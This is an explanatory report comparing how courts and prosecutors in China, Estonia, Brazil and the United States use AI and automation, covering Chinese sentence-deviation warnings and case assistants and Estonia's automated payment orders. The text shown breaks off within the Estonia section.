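# How China, Estonia, Brazil and the United States use AI in courts and prosecution

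## What courts use AI for, and how the four legal systems differ

Courts and prosecutors' offices in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) and simpler automation for work that judges, clerks and lawyers once did by hand. Software transcribes hearings, removes names from published judgments, groups similar cases, finds earlier rulings, drafts new ones, suggests sentences and scores defendants. In Estonia it also produces court orders for unpaid debts.

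Courts in China, Estonia, Brazil and the United States use AI and automation for different purposes. China's "smart courts" programme, which began in 2016, moved court work online and added data analysis and AI. Estonia automated payment orders, which courts issue for debts without a hearing and which become enforceable if the debtor does not object in time. Brazil's courts, which face very heavy caseloads, concentrated on sorting cases and drafting rulings. In American criminal courts, the best-known tool is the risk assessment instrument, a formula that uses facts about a defendant to score the chance that they will miss a court date or be arrested again.

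The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, keeps a public catalogue of AI tools for the judiciary through its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ). CEPEJ's *1st Report on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the judiciary* (2025) counted 125 tools, and its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counted 176. Of the 51 added tools, only two predict the outcome of litigation, while 33 offer decision support, a broad label for software that gives a judge or prosecutor a suggestion, score or draft to accept or reject.

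These counts are rough. National contacts supply most of the entries, most of the tools are European, and some countries list every module separately. In the copy of the catalogue in the Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), for example, Spain has five entries for functions of one document-analysis suite. The counts also don't measure benefit. AI reportedly speeds up legal work, but CEPEJ found no evidence so far that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, and countries have no systematic way of collecting data on its effects. For countries outside Europe, much of the public information comes from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*, which relies on explicit mentions of AI in official sources and mainly covers criminal proceedings. Both the catalogue and the atlas largely miss informal use, such as a clerk pasting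 a file into a chatbot.

### From clerical work to decision

Courts' uses of AI can be roughly ordered by how much of the decision they leave to a person.

Transcription and anonymisation are among the more clerical uses of AI in courts. Estonia's speech recogniser, Salme, produces a transcript a few seconds behind the speaker with a reported accuracy of about 92%, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026). If that figure counts words, roughly one word in twelve needs correcting. Clerks review the text. Krat, which removes personal data from Estonian judgments, at first confused names, addresses and identity numbers, so court staff had to check its output too.

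Courts also use AI to sort cases. The software doesn't decide the merits, but it affects which queue a case joins and which cases a court decides together. A German appeal court uses a program called OLGA to classify lawsuits over diesel emissions, of which it had more than 13,000 pending in October 2022. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice uses software to group appeals that raise the same legal question. Searching for similar cases comes a little closer to the judge's own work, because the results will shape the judge's idea of a normal outcome. China's Supreme People's Court has a system that finds past decisions resembling the case at hand.

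When AI drafts a judgment, the judge edits the text instead of writing it. A system at the Rio de Janeiro state court drafts judgments in the style of the individual judge, using that judge's earlier rulings. Editing is attractive because it is quicker than writing, but it also invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Some Chinese courts use software that suggests sentences, which bears directly on the outcome of a case. In a drunk-driving case, the judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level, and the software displays the average sentence in similar past cases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* notes that the judge may disregard this average. American risk scores instead forecast what a person will do. A judge can compare a suggested sentence with other judgments, but nothing in the case file can confirm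 or refute a forecast on the day of the hearing.

Automatic orders come closest to full automation. Estonian software prepares payment orders for claims of up to €8,000 from what the parties submit, and the orders have the force of judgments. The process is not fully automated, because court staff still handle matters such as jurisdiction and the delivery of documents, and a judge gets involved if there is a dispute. CEPEJ had received no reports of decisions made without any human supervision.

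A tool's official label does not always show where it belongs on this line. The catalogue lists Brazil's Sócrates under document search, although the tool's description includes recommending an action on each appeal. A tool's place on the line also does not show how much harm it could do. A €300 payment order that the debtor can stop by objecting is drafted entirely by machine, yet it matters far less than a mistaken risk score that helps keep someone in jail before trial.

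### Three kinds of software

The word "AI" covers three techniques here, and they go wrong in different ways.

Rule-based automation follows steps that a programmer has written. Brazil's POTI, a system of the Rio Grande do Norte state court, searches bank accounts for the sum owed in a tax enforcement case, updates the amount and moves the blocked money to an official account. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Brazil* (2026) classes it as simple automation without an "intelligent" model. Because the same input always gives the same output, a faulty rule repeats its error in every case, but a programmer can find and correct the faulty line.

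Statistical prediction replaces written rules with patterns from past cases. In its simplest form the software computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact about the case, such as the number of earlier convictions, and each w is a weight that developers estimate from old records. Modern systems use more complicated functions, but the dependence on old records remains. The High People's Court of Jiangsu, a Chinese province, has a platform that predicts a sentence from the case file, compares it with the sentence the judge actually chose and raises a sentence-deviation warning if the gap passes a fixed threshold. If past courts punished one group too harshly, the prediction will carry the harshness forward, and no single line of code will be at fault. The output also describes a group. A 30% risk of missing court means that about 30 in 100 past defendants with similar facts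 missed court. It leaves open whether this defendant is one of them.

Generative AI writes text, usually with a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of writing to predict which words come next. Brazil's APOIA, which began in a federal appeal court and is now available to courts nationally, uses models including ChatGPT and Gemini to summarise files, draft reports and identify the applicable law. Generative AI typically errs by inventing something plausible, such as a nonexistent precedent with an ordinary-looking case number. These errors are harder to spot than a garbled transcript because they look like correct answers.

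The mix of AI uses in courts is changing. Earlier entries in the CEPEJ catalogue were mostly about general digitalisation, while those from 2025 focus heavily on generative AI and language processing. In Brazil, a survey by the courts' administrative council found 178 AI initiatives, most of them predictive or analytical, and nearly half of the courts reported some use of generative AI in 2024.

The line between rule-based and statistical tools is not always clear. Researchers who build a risk assessment instrument often estimate its weights statistically, then round them into points that a clerk can add up by following a rule. The Council of Europe's convention on AI covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, points out that rule-based tools may not meet such definitions but can still have substantial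 effects on litigants. A person whose bank account POTI has blocked is affected in the same way whichever technique it used, but the classification may determine which legal duties bind the court.

### The four systems

Lawyers group legal systems into families, or legal traditions. In civil law countries the main source of law is a set of codes, and judges typically join the judiciary early and make a career of it. They also tend to take an active part in establishing the facts. In common law countries earlier judgments bind later courts, judges usually come to the bench after years as practising lawyers, and the two sides run the trial. Real systems borrow from each other, so the labels are only a starting point.

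| | China | Estonia | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tradition | Civil law codes within a socialist system | Civil law | Civil law, with some binding precedent | Common law |
| Route to the bench | Appointment by people's congresses | Lower courts: appointment by the president on the Supreme Court's proposal | Competitive examination; president and Senate fill the top courts | Federal: president and Senate; states: election or appointment |
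| Running of the courts | Court hierarchy under Party leadership | Council and justice ministry, with a 2026 reform shifting power to the courts | National Council of Justice (CNJ) | Federal and state judiciaries, each separately |
| Lead in a criminal case | Police investigate; procuratorate charges and also supervises the courts | Prosecutor's Office directs the investigation and prosecutes | Police investigate; independent prosecution service charges | Police investigate; local, mostly elected prosecutors charge |

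China's courts answer to the Communist Party and say so openly. The Supreme People's Court's *SPC reviews judicial data for first three quarters* (2025) credits courts at all levels with upholding the Party's "absolute leadership". The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPP Procuratorial Committee renews focus on case-handling performance* (2026) identifies Ying Yong as both the country's chief prosecutor and secretary of the institution's Party leadership group. For many years, junior judges needed a division head's signature before issuing a judgment, but the top court has cut back this practice over the past decade.

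Software that records how each judge sentences is being added to a Chinese court system that already scores its judges. China Justice Observer, a legal news site, describes an appraisal scheme with 31 indicators for the fairness, efficiency and effect of trials, and its *SPC Improves Performance Evaluation of Judges* (2021) reports that the top court later set different indicators for different levels of court. The scheme has drawn criticism, and Caixin's *Why China's Judicial System Is Reforming Its Rigid Evaluation Criteria* (2025) covers an effort to loosen it. But in November 2025 the Supreme People's Court was still reporting that results on five indicators were better than expected and seven had stayed within a reasonable range.

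Estonia protects individual judges strongly but has been slower to free the courts from government administration. Under the *Courts Act* (2002), passed by the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, judges hold office for life and only a court judgment can remove them. The text in force until 30 September 2026 let a government minister appoint the chief judges of the district courts. Heiki Loot, in the Estonian Supreme Court's yearbook, calls this a model centred on the executive. On 17 June 2026 the Riigikogu passed a reform that makes the lower courts independent institutions that run their own administration and budgets, with a council directing strategy.

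Judges elect five of the new council's eleven members, and two are members of parliament, according to the European Commission's *Country-Specific Institutional Background* (2026). The European Commission's *Country Chapter on the rule of law situation in Estonia* (2026) criticises this makeup because European standards call for at least half the members to be judges chosen by their peers, and for no active politicians with a vote. It also reports that 59% of the public and 71% of companies rate the independence of Estonian courts as fairly or very good. Under the older division of labour, the ministry added an AI assistant to the courts' digital case file at the end of 2025.

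In Brazil, the equivalent powers belong to the National Council of Justice (CNJ), created by a 2004 constitutional amendment. Nine of its fifteen members come from the judiciary, and it can issue rules for courts across the country, including rules on AI. Most judges enter through a public examination, and promotion alternates between seniority and merit, which includes productivity. Productivity matters because the volume of cases is so high. Brazilian judges issue an average of nine final judgments per working day, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Brazil also differs from the traditional civil law model because its 2015 code of civil procedure makes rulings in certain test cases binding on lower courts. This gives courts an obvious use for software that detects repeated legal questions.

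The United States has more than fifty court systems and no body like Brazil's CNJ with authority over all of them. Federal judges have life tenure, while voters in most states elect or retain at least some of their judges. Local prosecutors, who are also elected in most states, decide what to charge and obtain the great majority of convictions through plea bargains. A county or state can therefore adopt a risk score that its neighbour rejects. Because the parties lead the case, it is mainly the defence lawyer who must challenge a score, often with little time and no statistician to help.

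### Tradition and politics as separate variables

Legal tradition concerns how courts find the law and conduct a case, while the political system determines who can reward, overrule or remove the people who run the courts. A country can change one and keep the other. Estonia's courts applied codes under Soviet one-party rule and still do under an elected parliament. Brazil kept its codes and career judges through the military government of 1964 to 1985.

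China, Estonia and Brazil all have civil law systems, but China is under one-party rule, while Estonia and Brazil hold competitive elections. The United States also holds competitive elections but has a common law system. If legal tradition shaped how courts use software, we would expect similar use in the three civil law countries, whereas if politics did, China should differ from the other three. The comparison includes no common law country under one-party rule, and four cases cannot rule out other causes, such as caseload or the quality of a country's digital records.

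These tools differ, but they can be compared by who checks them, who can see them, and who can challenge them.

Human oversight in an individual case means that a person can check, change or reject what the software produces. A court administration body such as the CNJ can also set rules for the tools that all judges use. The formal power to reject an output does little good if a judge has no time to use it. A judge who issues nine final judgments in an eight-hour day has less than an hour for each, including hearings and reading.

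A party may know only that the court used software, may also know which facts went in and how much each one counted, or may have access to the code and data behind it. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found that Estonian debtors learn that their case is going through an expedited procedure, but the official description does not expressly tell them that the first decision is semi-automatic.

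Defendants often need to know how a result was reached to challenge it, since they can hardly dispute the weight of a factor that nobody has disclosed. Estonian payment orders are an exception, because a debtor's objection stops the order whether or not the debtor knows that a computer wrote it.

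## Case assistants and sentence warnings in Chinese courts

Chinese courts combine rule-based, statistical and generative software, often within a single case. Many of the tools save judges work and also give their superiors a record of that work. The smart courts programme began as local experiments in which courts hired technology companies to build systems, and national standards came later. In *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?*, Papagianneas (2024) traces how this left China with platforms that were hard to connect. China has no single system, but the same steps recur in many provinces, and a criminal case in Shanghai goes through most of them.

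### From the electronic file to the draft judgment

The software can only work on electronic documents. In 2016 the Supreme People's Court told courts to create the electronic file while a case was in progress instead of scanning the paper afterwards. This instruction at first only gave court staff more work, but Papagianneas treats it as a foundation of the whole programme because it supplied the data that later tools depend on.

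Once the file is electronic, a program extracts facts such as who did what, when, how much they took and whether they confessed. Faxin, a national recommendation system that the top court launched in 2016 and later built into courts' case-handling platforms, assembles these details into what Papagianneas calls a "portrait" of the case. The later steps depend on this portrait, so if the program misses that a defendant turned himself in, which counts in his favour under Chinese sentencing rules, it will retrieve the wrong comparison cases and probably propose too long a sentence. The judge can correct the portrait but has to notice the omission first.

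Shanghai's 206 System checks whether a case file contains each piece of evidence that legal standards require and points out the gaps. The city's High People's Court built it with iFlytek, a speech recognition company. More than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecutors' offices and the police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the standards to write into the code, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Its makers wanted to prevent wrongful convictions, which official media traced to weak or illegal evidence, careless examination of evidence and differences between the officials who handle cases. Several provinces, including Anhui and Guizhou, have since adopted similar iFlytek systems.

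A Shanghai police officer claimed in 2019 that the software made it impossible to invent evidence or leave it out. The claim about omissions is believable, since a program can easily detect a missing document, but a false confession with all the right signatures would probably pass its checks. Chinese judges find it hard to contest evidence that the police have gathered, and Papagianneas suggests that the software gives courts some leverage to insist on proper procedure. The software also increased the workload of police and prosecutors, who resisted it.

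At the hearing, the 206 System displays evidence on the courtroom screens in response to spoken commands and transcribes what the judge, prosecutor and defendant say, according to Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant*. It also records closed meetings, including those of the judges who decide the case and those of the adjudication committee, a group of senior judges that takes up difficult cases. Cui Yadong, a former president of the Shanghai High People's Court, expects these recordings to make officials follow procedure more closely. Papagianneas thinks their effect on judges is unclear.

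The next step is the search for similar cases. Faxin sorts its results by authority as well as resemblance, with the Supreme People's Court's "guiding cases" at the top and reference cases from provincial high courts lower down. Luo (2026), summarizing fieldwork and document analysis in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports that judges must run this search before they rule and that internal court authorities often define what counts as similar. That definition can settle the outcome. For example, a drunk driver who dented a parked car could be grouped with drivers who had the same blood alcohol level or with drivers who caused the same damage, and the usual sentence may differ between the two groups.

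Chinese sentencing guidelines already give judges a method close to arithmetic, which makes sentencing attractive to automate. The Chinese-language article *A Substantive Approach to Standardising Sentencing in the Age of AI* (Wang Yijue, 2025) illustrates the method with an ordinary theft of 8,000 yuan. The judge sets a starting point based on the first 3,000 yuan, the minimum for this offence, and adds time for the remaining 5,000 yuan to reach a base sentence. The judge then raises or lowers the base sentence for circumstances such as earlier convictions, a confession or compensation to the victim.

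The developers of the 206 System also train it on past judgments, from which they extract the statutory range, the base sentence, the final sentence and the circumstances of the case. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, count more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the accused. Both judges and prosecutors see the resulting recommendation.

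Courts differ in how much of the final step, drafting the judgment, they leave to the judge. Guo and Yang (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*, contrast Shanghai, where the software suggests a sentence for reference, with Suzhou, a city in Jiangsu province. In clear and simple cases, the Suzhou system extracts the information, applies the rules and writes the judgment, and the judge only has to confirm it. Guo and Yang find this faster but think it partly undermines the judge's autonomy. Judges in both cities may reject the software's output, but rejecting a finished judgment takes more work than rejecting a suggested sentence because the judge has to write a new one.

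Sprick, in *AI for China's Courts*, cites a 2023 report on court technology in which more than 97% of Chinese courts had automatic case recommendation and 91% had sentencing tools. The report also listed generative AI in 98% of courts. It is hard to believe that so many had large language models by then, so the figure probably includes older programs that fill in templates. These percentages count courts that have a tool, and the share of judges who rely on it may be much lower.

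### How a sentence-deviation warning works

Courts in Jiangsu use the suggested sentence as a check on the judge. The law school of Southeast University developed an early version of the warning system with the provincial high court. According to the university's *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School*, many local courts in the province were using it when it won a legal newspaper's award in July 2018. The Diplomat (2019) described attempts by courts elsewhere to build an "abnormal judgment warning" that would compare each ruling with similar ones, both to assist and to supervise judges.

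The Jiangsu platform now has five modules: similar cases, legal references, sentencing assistance, error correction and the deviation warning. It therefore proposes a sentence and then compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one. A judge who has read the proposal can presumably guess which sentence will not trigger an alert.

Suppose that the software predicts 24 months for a theft and the judge imposes 36. (These figures are only an illustration.) The simplest way to compute the deviation is

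deviation = |imposed − predicted| ÷ predicted = |36 − 24| ÷ 24 = 50%.

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice gives neither the formula nor the threshold that Jiangsu uses, and both affect whether a judge gets a warning. If the system predicted 24 months and the judge imposed 36, dividing the 12-month difference by the predicted sentence would give a 50% deviation, enough to trigger a warning at a 40% threshold. Dividing it by the imposed sentence would give 33%, which would not. A percentage rule is also strictest with short sentences. Six months instead of a predicted four is a 50% deviation, while 150 months instead of 120 is only 25%, although the second defendant serves an extra 30 months and the first an extra two.

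After an alert, judges on the platforms that Luo studied have to justify the deviation to their court's leadership before they can proceed, and some platforms automatically propose a "correction". The judge in the example may well be right about the 36 months and is formally free to impose them, but has to explain them to superiors, while accepting 24 months requires no explanation. The system can only catch mistakes that deviate from its prediction, because no alert appears when a judge follows a bad prediction.

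An alert is also ambiguous. *Research on AI-Assisted Judicial Decision-Making*, a study in Chinese of 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018, shows how such software can work. The researchers trained four neural networks to predict the sentence from the court's account of the facts and its reasoning, then subtracted the prediction from the sentence imposed. A large difference may mean that the judge was unusually harsh or lenient, that the case had an unusual feature which the text barely mentioned, or that the network was wrong. Judges also write the text used for the prediction, so a judge who leaves out a mitigating fact will raise the predicted sentence and may escape the alert. The Jiangsu platform uses the case file instead, which should make this harder.

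Wang makes a related criticism, that the warning compares only total sentences. A judge sets a sentence partly for the seriousness of the offence and partly to prevent further crime, and the warning cannot show which part caused the gap. It therefore gives developers little information for improving the model. If a judge added a year because the defendant had reoffended three times, the judge would have to supply that reason.

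Wu Yuhao's *The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion* (2021, also in Chinese) measured how much sentences vary between judges, which is the problem the warnings address. It analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Differences between judges explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective practice, a few departed from it markedly, and even fewer did so for several kinds of offence.

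That effect is real, and a defendant sentenced by one of the outlier judges has good reason to complain. Wu Yuhao wants courts to identify and correct those judges and to respect the discretion of the others. This is a better use of the data than an alert on each case. If a judge sentences thieves well above the norm in 200 cases, the quirks of the individual cases will largely cancel out, and the pattern is evidence about the judge. A single gap may reflect only an unusual case, and many alerts probably do, since the choice of judge explains so little of the variation.

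### Faxin, Shenzhen and Suzhou

In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced its own large language model, the Faxin Legal Foundation model, which shares its name with the older recommendation system. Sprick lists four sources of training data: China Judgements Online, with almost 160 million decisions; a smaller database of selected and edited cases; the Faxin library of laws, cases and academic writing; and an internal platform where court staff get guidance on applying the law. The court's publishing house manages the project. A Tsinghua University laboratory and the company ModelBest did the technical work, building on a model derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

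The model learns from old judgments how courts have decided, and from the edited cases and internal guidance how the top court wants them to decide. The publisher advertises a "correct political orientation", and official rules require AI for the courts to follow "socialist core values" from development through to use.

Sprick could not establish how the court had tested Faxin. Other Chinese legal models have been tested on LawBench, a set of tests whose development was led by a state laboratory at Nanjing University. They did well at predicting sentences and calculating damages but much worse at citing the right article of law or applying it. A model can apparently learn the usual sentence for a type of theft without being able to state the rule behind it. Today's language models are far more capable, so these results are a poor guide to them, and Faxin has no LawBench score.

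A good score on LawBench would also need careful interpretation. The benchmark includes questions from the national judicial examination, and one question is which of four phrases is not part of the socialist rule of law. The correct answer is "openness and fairness". The other three phrases, including "serving the bigger picture", are part of it.

Nearly all claims about the benefits of these systems come from the institutions that run them. In 2022 the journalist Stephen Chen reported on an article by the director of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, who said that the smart court system reached the desk of every working judge. The director also wrote that AI had cut judges' workload by more than a third.

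In 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court launched an assistant built on the top court's AI model. It covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, from filing to document preparation. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, relays the court's announcement that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the Guangdong provincial average. The court said that dozens of other cities would introduce the system.

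The announcement shows that judges finished more cases, but it does not compare them with similar judges who worked without the assistant, so it cannot show how much of the increase the assistant caused. The *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (Zhu, 2026) records that Chinese courts concluded 8.9% more matters in 2025 than in 2024. At that rate, Shenzhen's average would have grown from 495 to about 539. The remaining increase of 205 cases per judge could be due to AI, a local surge in lawsuits, more support staff or a shift towards simplified procedures.

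The year 2024 is also not a clean baseline, because the assistant was running for part of it. Shenzhen's judges already had heavy caseloads, averaging 495 cases each in 2024, compared with a provincial average of 483 in 2025.

The total also does not measure quality. At about 250 working days a year, 744 cases is roughly three a day, and the announcement does not include how many of these judgments a higher court later changed. The total is even less informative about sentencing, because criminal cases make up only 4% of the matters in Chinese courts.

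About 655 judges in Suzhou used a "judicial assistant" on 132,000 cases, according to a report by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, cited in China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025). In most cases, the time for reviewing files and drafting documents fell by about half. The newspaper gives the period as 1 January 2024 to 31 January, presumably of 2025, since otherwise each judge would have handled 200 cases in a month.

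There is again no comparison group, and the article does not explain whether anyone timed the judges or simply asked them. Reviewing and drafting are also only part of the job. If they took up 60% of a judge's day, halving that time would free 30% of the day. Time is also an uncertain measure because a judge can finish a file sooner by reading it carelessly.

Wu and Lin compare cases handled with and without the 206 System, using data from Shanghai's prosecutors' office. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors proposed with the system's help and 65.6% of those proposed without it.

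Prosecutors may have used the system more often in routine cases, which go faster and cause less disagreement anyway. Judges can also consult the same system, so a prosecutor and a judge may agree simply because both saw the same number. The acceptance rates may therefore reflect consistency, but they are not evidence that the number was right. Guo and Yang note that no data clearly show AI to be more accurate than judicial officers in decisions such as detention and parole.

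### Consistency against discretion

The argument for these tools starts from the fair complaint that people who commit the same crime can get different sentences depending on the judge. Wu Yuhao's figures show that this happened to some extent in Beijing. Wu and Lin, who criticize other aspects of the 206 System, think it appears to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentences more consistent. A visible norm may also protect judges, who can point to it on the screen if a powerful person presses them to go easy on a friend.

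But Wang worries that predictions pull judges towards past sentencing levels, whether or not those levels were just. Suppose that the right sentence for some offence is 18 months, and that past courts gave anything from 12 to 36 months, with an average of 24. Software that brings every sentence to between 22 and 26 months makes sentencing much more uniform, but it also ensures that nobody gets 18 months.

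Wang points to the 2011 summer riots in England, after which courts imposed harsher sentences to deter others and the appeal court backed them. A model trained on those cases would treat sentences set for an emergency as normal for the offence. Wang proposes that lawmakers and courts settle what punishment is for, and how to rank its aims, before developers build that ranking into the software.

Judges in one Jiangsu court told Luo that their drafting platform offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room to add their own views before a judgment became final. Luo also found that judges reversed the order of reasoning, starting from the recommended outcome and then looking for precedents to support it. Wu and Lin found that prosecutors in Shanghai also found it very hard to depart from a number once it was on the screen, even when the facts of the case might have justified doing so.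 This is automation bias, made stronger because people who resist it may have to answer for doing so. Litigants are affected too, because filing systems that rely on keywords may reject a claim that fits no standard category.

Shared blame also gives judges a reason to follow the software. Wu and Lin describe how the judge, the prosecutor and the developer can each blame the others or the algorithm for a wrong sentence, so that nobody is held responsible. Sprick expects judges to find this comforting in politically sensitive cases, where they would rather not decide alone. A judge who departs from the software and gets the sentence wrong has nobody to share the blame.

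The deepest disagreement is about superiors' control over judges. Chinese judges already worked under performance scores and senior colleagues who reviewed their work. *The Judge in Full View*, a Chinese-language article by Fan Chuanming, describes how software has shifted supervision from checks before and after a case to checks throughout it. Supervisors can see each stage and every action leaves a trace, but judges cannot see what their supervisors do. Fan grants that this makes judges follow the rules more closely, but expects judgments to become more alike in form, because standardised assessment rewards similarity.

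Court documents describe the same shift with approval. In a tender for the supervision part of their "digital court", Shanghai's courts ask for warning points in the case-handling software, from filing until after judgment, so that supervision moves from after the event to before it. The warnings are meant to reveal poor quality, procedural errors and signs of corruption. In Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, each court chooses in advance which kinds of case the software should flag, and the system then alerts a higher-ranked court, where a person decides what to do, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*.

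One reason for Yibin's reform was that senior officials feared their supervision would look like illegitimate interference. An automatic flag gives them a rule to cite, which may restrain arbitrary meddling while making regular intervention easier. One provincial high court described the change to Luo as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person", but in Yibin at least, people still monitor the flags.

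By contrast, a 2019 French law bans the use of judges' and clerks' personal data to evaluate, compare or predict their professional conduct, according to Wang. Supervisors who use deviation warnings to assess a named judge do much of what the French ban is meant to prevent.

In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) caution against imagining an all-seeing machine. They found that the data were incomplete and that courts often had not tested their algorithms, and they warned that the technology could weaken judicial authority and create new blind spots for the state. Their account predates the language models. The worry about judges largely remains despite these flaws, because an inaccurate tool can still discipline judges who want to avoid an alert, even if they don't believe its prediction.

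The fieldwork on judges is detailed but contains few numbers. Luo quotes judges and officials but does not count how often an alert changed a sentence. A study comparing Jiangsu's sentences before and after the warnings were introduced would help, but a narrower spread would not settle the argument, because both sides predict one. Supporters think judges will stop being arbitrary, while critics think they will become afraid to differ. The most useful evidence would come from defendants with rare and strong mitigating facts. The critics' fears would look exaggerated if these defendants still received clearly lighter sentences, but the critics would have a point if the sentences moved towards the average.

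The official position is that AI only assists judges, and the Supreme People's Court wrote this into its Opinions of 2022. *On Digital Courts* (Jia Yu, 2024), published in Chinese while Jia was president of Shanghai's high court, makes the judge's unchanged role the first principle of digital courts. Jia also praises these courts for "uninterrupted" quality checks and risk warnings, and evidently sees no conflict between such monitoring and that principle.

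In March 2026 the president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhang Jun, went further, warning in his annual report to the national legislature that reliance on algorithms could compromise fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Zhang said that such systems must be developed steadily and prudently, that AI must keep its "assistive" role, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Zhu points out that the same report was the first to have a separate section on digital courts. The top court still wants AI to be fully part of judicial work by 2030.

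Zhang's warning may well be sincere, and the rule about responsibility is useful because a judge cannot excuse a bad ruling by blaming the software. But the rule does not address the alerts, so a judge who is solely responsible for a sentence can still have to explain to court leaders why it differs from the prediction.

Two of the scholars' proposals address this more directly. Wang would let judges depart from a predicted sentence with few conditions. Wu and Lin suggest that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. Their approach would be easy to try, but it would save time only when the judge and the software agree, and a court that expects three judgments a day may not welcome the time spent on the other cases.

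## Automated payment orders in Estonia

Most claims for small debts in Estonia never reach a judge, and the courts have worked this way since 2006. China's top court, by contrast, insists that only judges can decide cases, whatever the software suggests. Estonia became known abroad for a "robot judge" project, which its government denies ever having had.

In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge". After many enquiries, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), saying there had never been such a project in the Estonian public sector, "or even an ambition" to start one.

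The ministry's denial was narrow, because it also wrote in the same statement that it wanted to automate steps in every type of court procedure, including procedural decisions where possible, and that payment orders could one day run autonomously. Chief Justice Villu Kõve had gone further in February 2020. In a remark quoted by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, he did not rule out AI handling some standard matters from beginning to end, with people stepping in only for disputes and appeals. So Estonia had no plan to replace its judges, but it did have automated court decisions that did not require AI.

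### From claim to enforcement

Creditors apply for payment orders online through the national e-File system, for claims of up to €8,000. They describe the debt and the evidence for it but do not have to attach documents. Every application in the country goes to one department, which is in the Haapsalu courthouse of the Pärnu District Court, according to the European e-Justice Portal.

The court first sends the debtor a proposal to pay. If the debtor objects, the case can continue as an ordinary lawsuit before a judge. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the system produces the payment order. *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (Härmand, 2023) explains that this automatically generated order is a final decision, which the creditor can enforce like any other judgment.

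| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Receives it electronically | The creditor fills it in |
| First checks | Tracks the status of the case | Court staff check jurisdiction and the debtor's address and contacts |
| Payment proposal | Writes it and sends it out | Court staff make sure that it reaches the debtor |
| Waiting period | Monitors the deadline | The debtor pays, objects or does nothing |
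| Payment order | Writes and sends it, with no signature | Nobody, if all has gone normally |
| Objection | | A judge hears the case if it goes on as a lawsuit |

All the software in this table is rule-based. Leaving out some details, the rule for issuing an order is

order = (claim ≤ €8,000) and (debtor notified) and (deadline passed) and (no payment) and (no objection).

Estonian courts decide payment order applications without examining whether the claim is justified, according to *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs* (Kalamees, Sein and Saare, 2025), a study of payment orders in the European Union that University of Tartu lawyers wrote for the justice ministry. The EU's procedure for cross-border debts is a little stricter because the court must reject clearly unfounded claims. Germany also automates most of its payment order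 cases, and Austria handles nearly all of the procedure electronically.

Luha, an analyst in the justice ministry's courts division, reports in the courts' yearbook that the department dealt with 33,934 debt claims in 2025. It granted 21,451 (63%), transferred 7,497 (22%) to ordinary proceedings, dismissed 750 and closed 4,236. It also handled 932 child support claims, granting 43% and transferring 37%. Since a transfer generally follows an objection, parents appear to contest these claims much more often than other debtors do.

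The 63% figure does not show that those claims were sound. Debtors may stay silent because they owe the money, because the letter frightened them, or because they found the law hard to understand, and the software treats them all alike.

Debt claims took 60 days on average, compared with 385 days for lawsuits that a judge decided on the merits. This is not a fair comparison, because hardly any debtors contest the claims. Most of the 60 days is presumably spent finding the debtor and waiting for an answer, which faster software would not shorten.

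### Why the courts stopped consumer credit claims

A procedure that relies on the debtor to object works well when debtors know their rights, but the EU Court of Justice assumes that consumers often do not. They sign contracts written by the other side and may not realise that a term is unfair, so they may never complain about it. Kalamees and colleagues trace a line of judgments in which the court first allowed national judges to look for unfair terms on their own initiative and later required them to. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the court extended this duty to payment orders, on certain conditions. It has also ruled that a heavy workload does not excuse judges from this check.

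In 2012, Kõve and other legal writers were already discussing whether the Spanish judgment meant the end of the Estonian procedure. The legislature made only a modest change, which took effect in 2018. Courts must now refuse a payment order against a consumer if the contract's standard terms set too high a rate of late interest, or if the credit costs more than the legal maximum. Both tests compare two numbers, so they suit an automated procedure.

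Responsible lending is harder to test. Before granting a loan, a lender must assess whether the consumer can repay it, and a court reviewing that assessment needs to know what the lender asked, what the borrower answered and whether the conclusion was reasonable. The EU Court of Justice has held that national courts must examine the assessment on their own initiative. Kalamees and colleagues point out that it has not yet ruled on whether they must do so in a payment order procedure. Estonia's Supreme Court held on 24 November 2023 that lenders must prove responsible lending in that procedure too, and that the court must check it. The duty that halted the Estonian procedure therefore rests on Estonian judges' interpretation of EU law.

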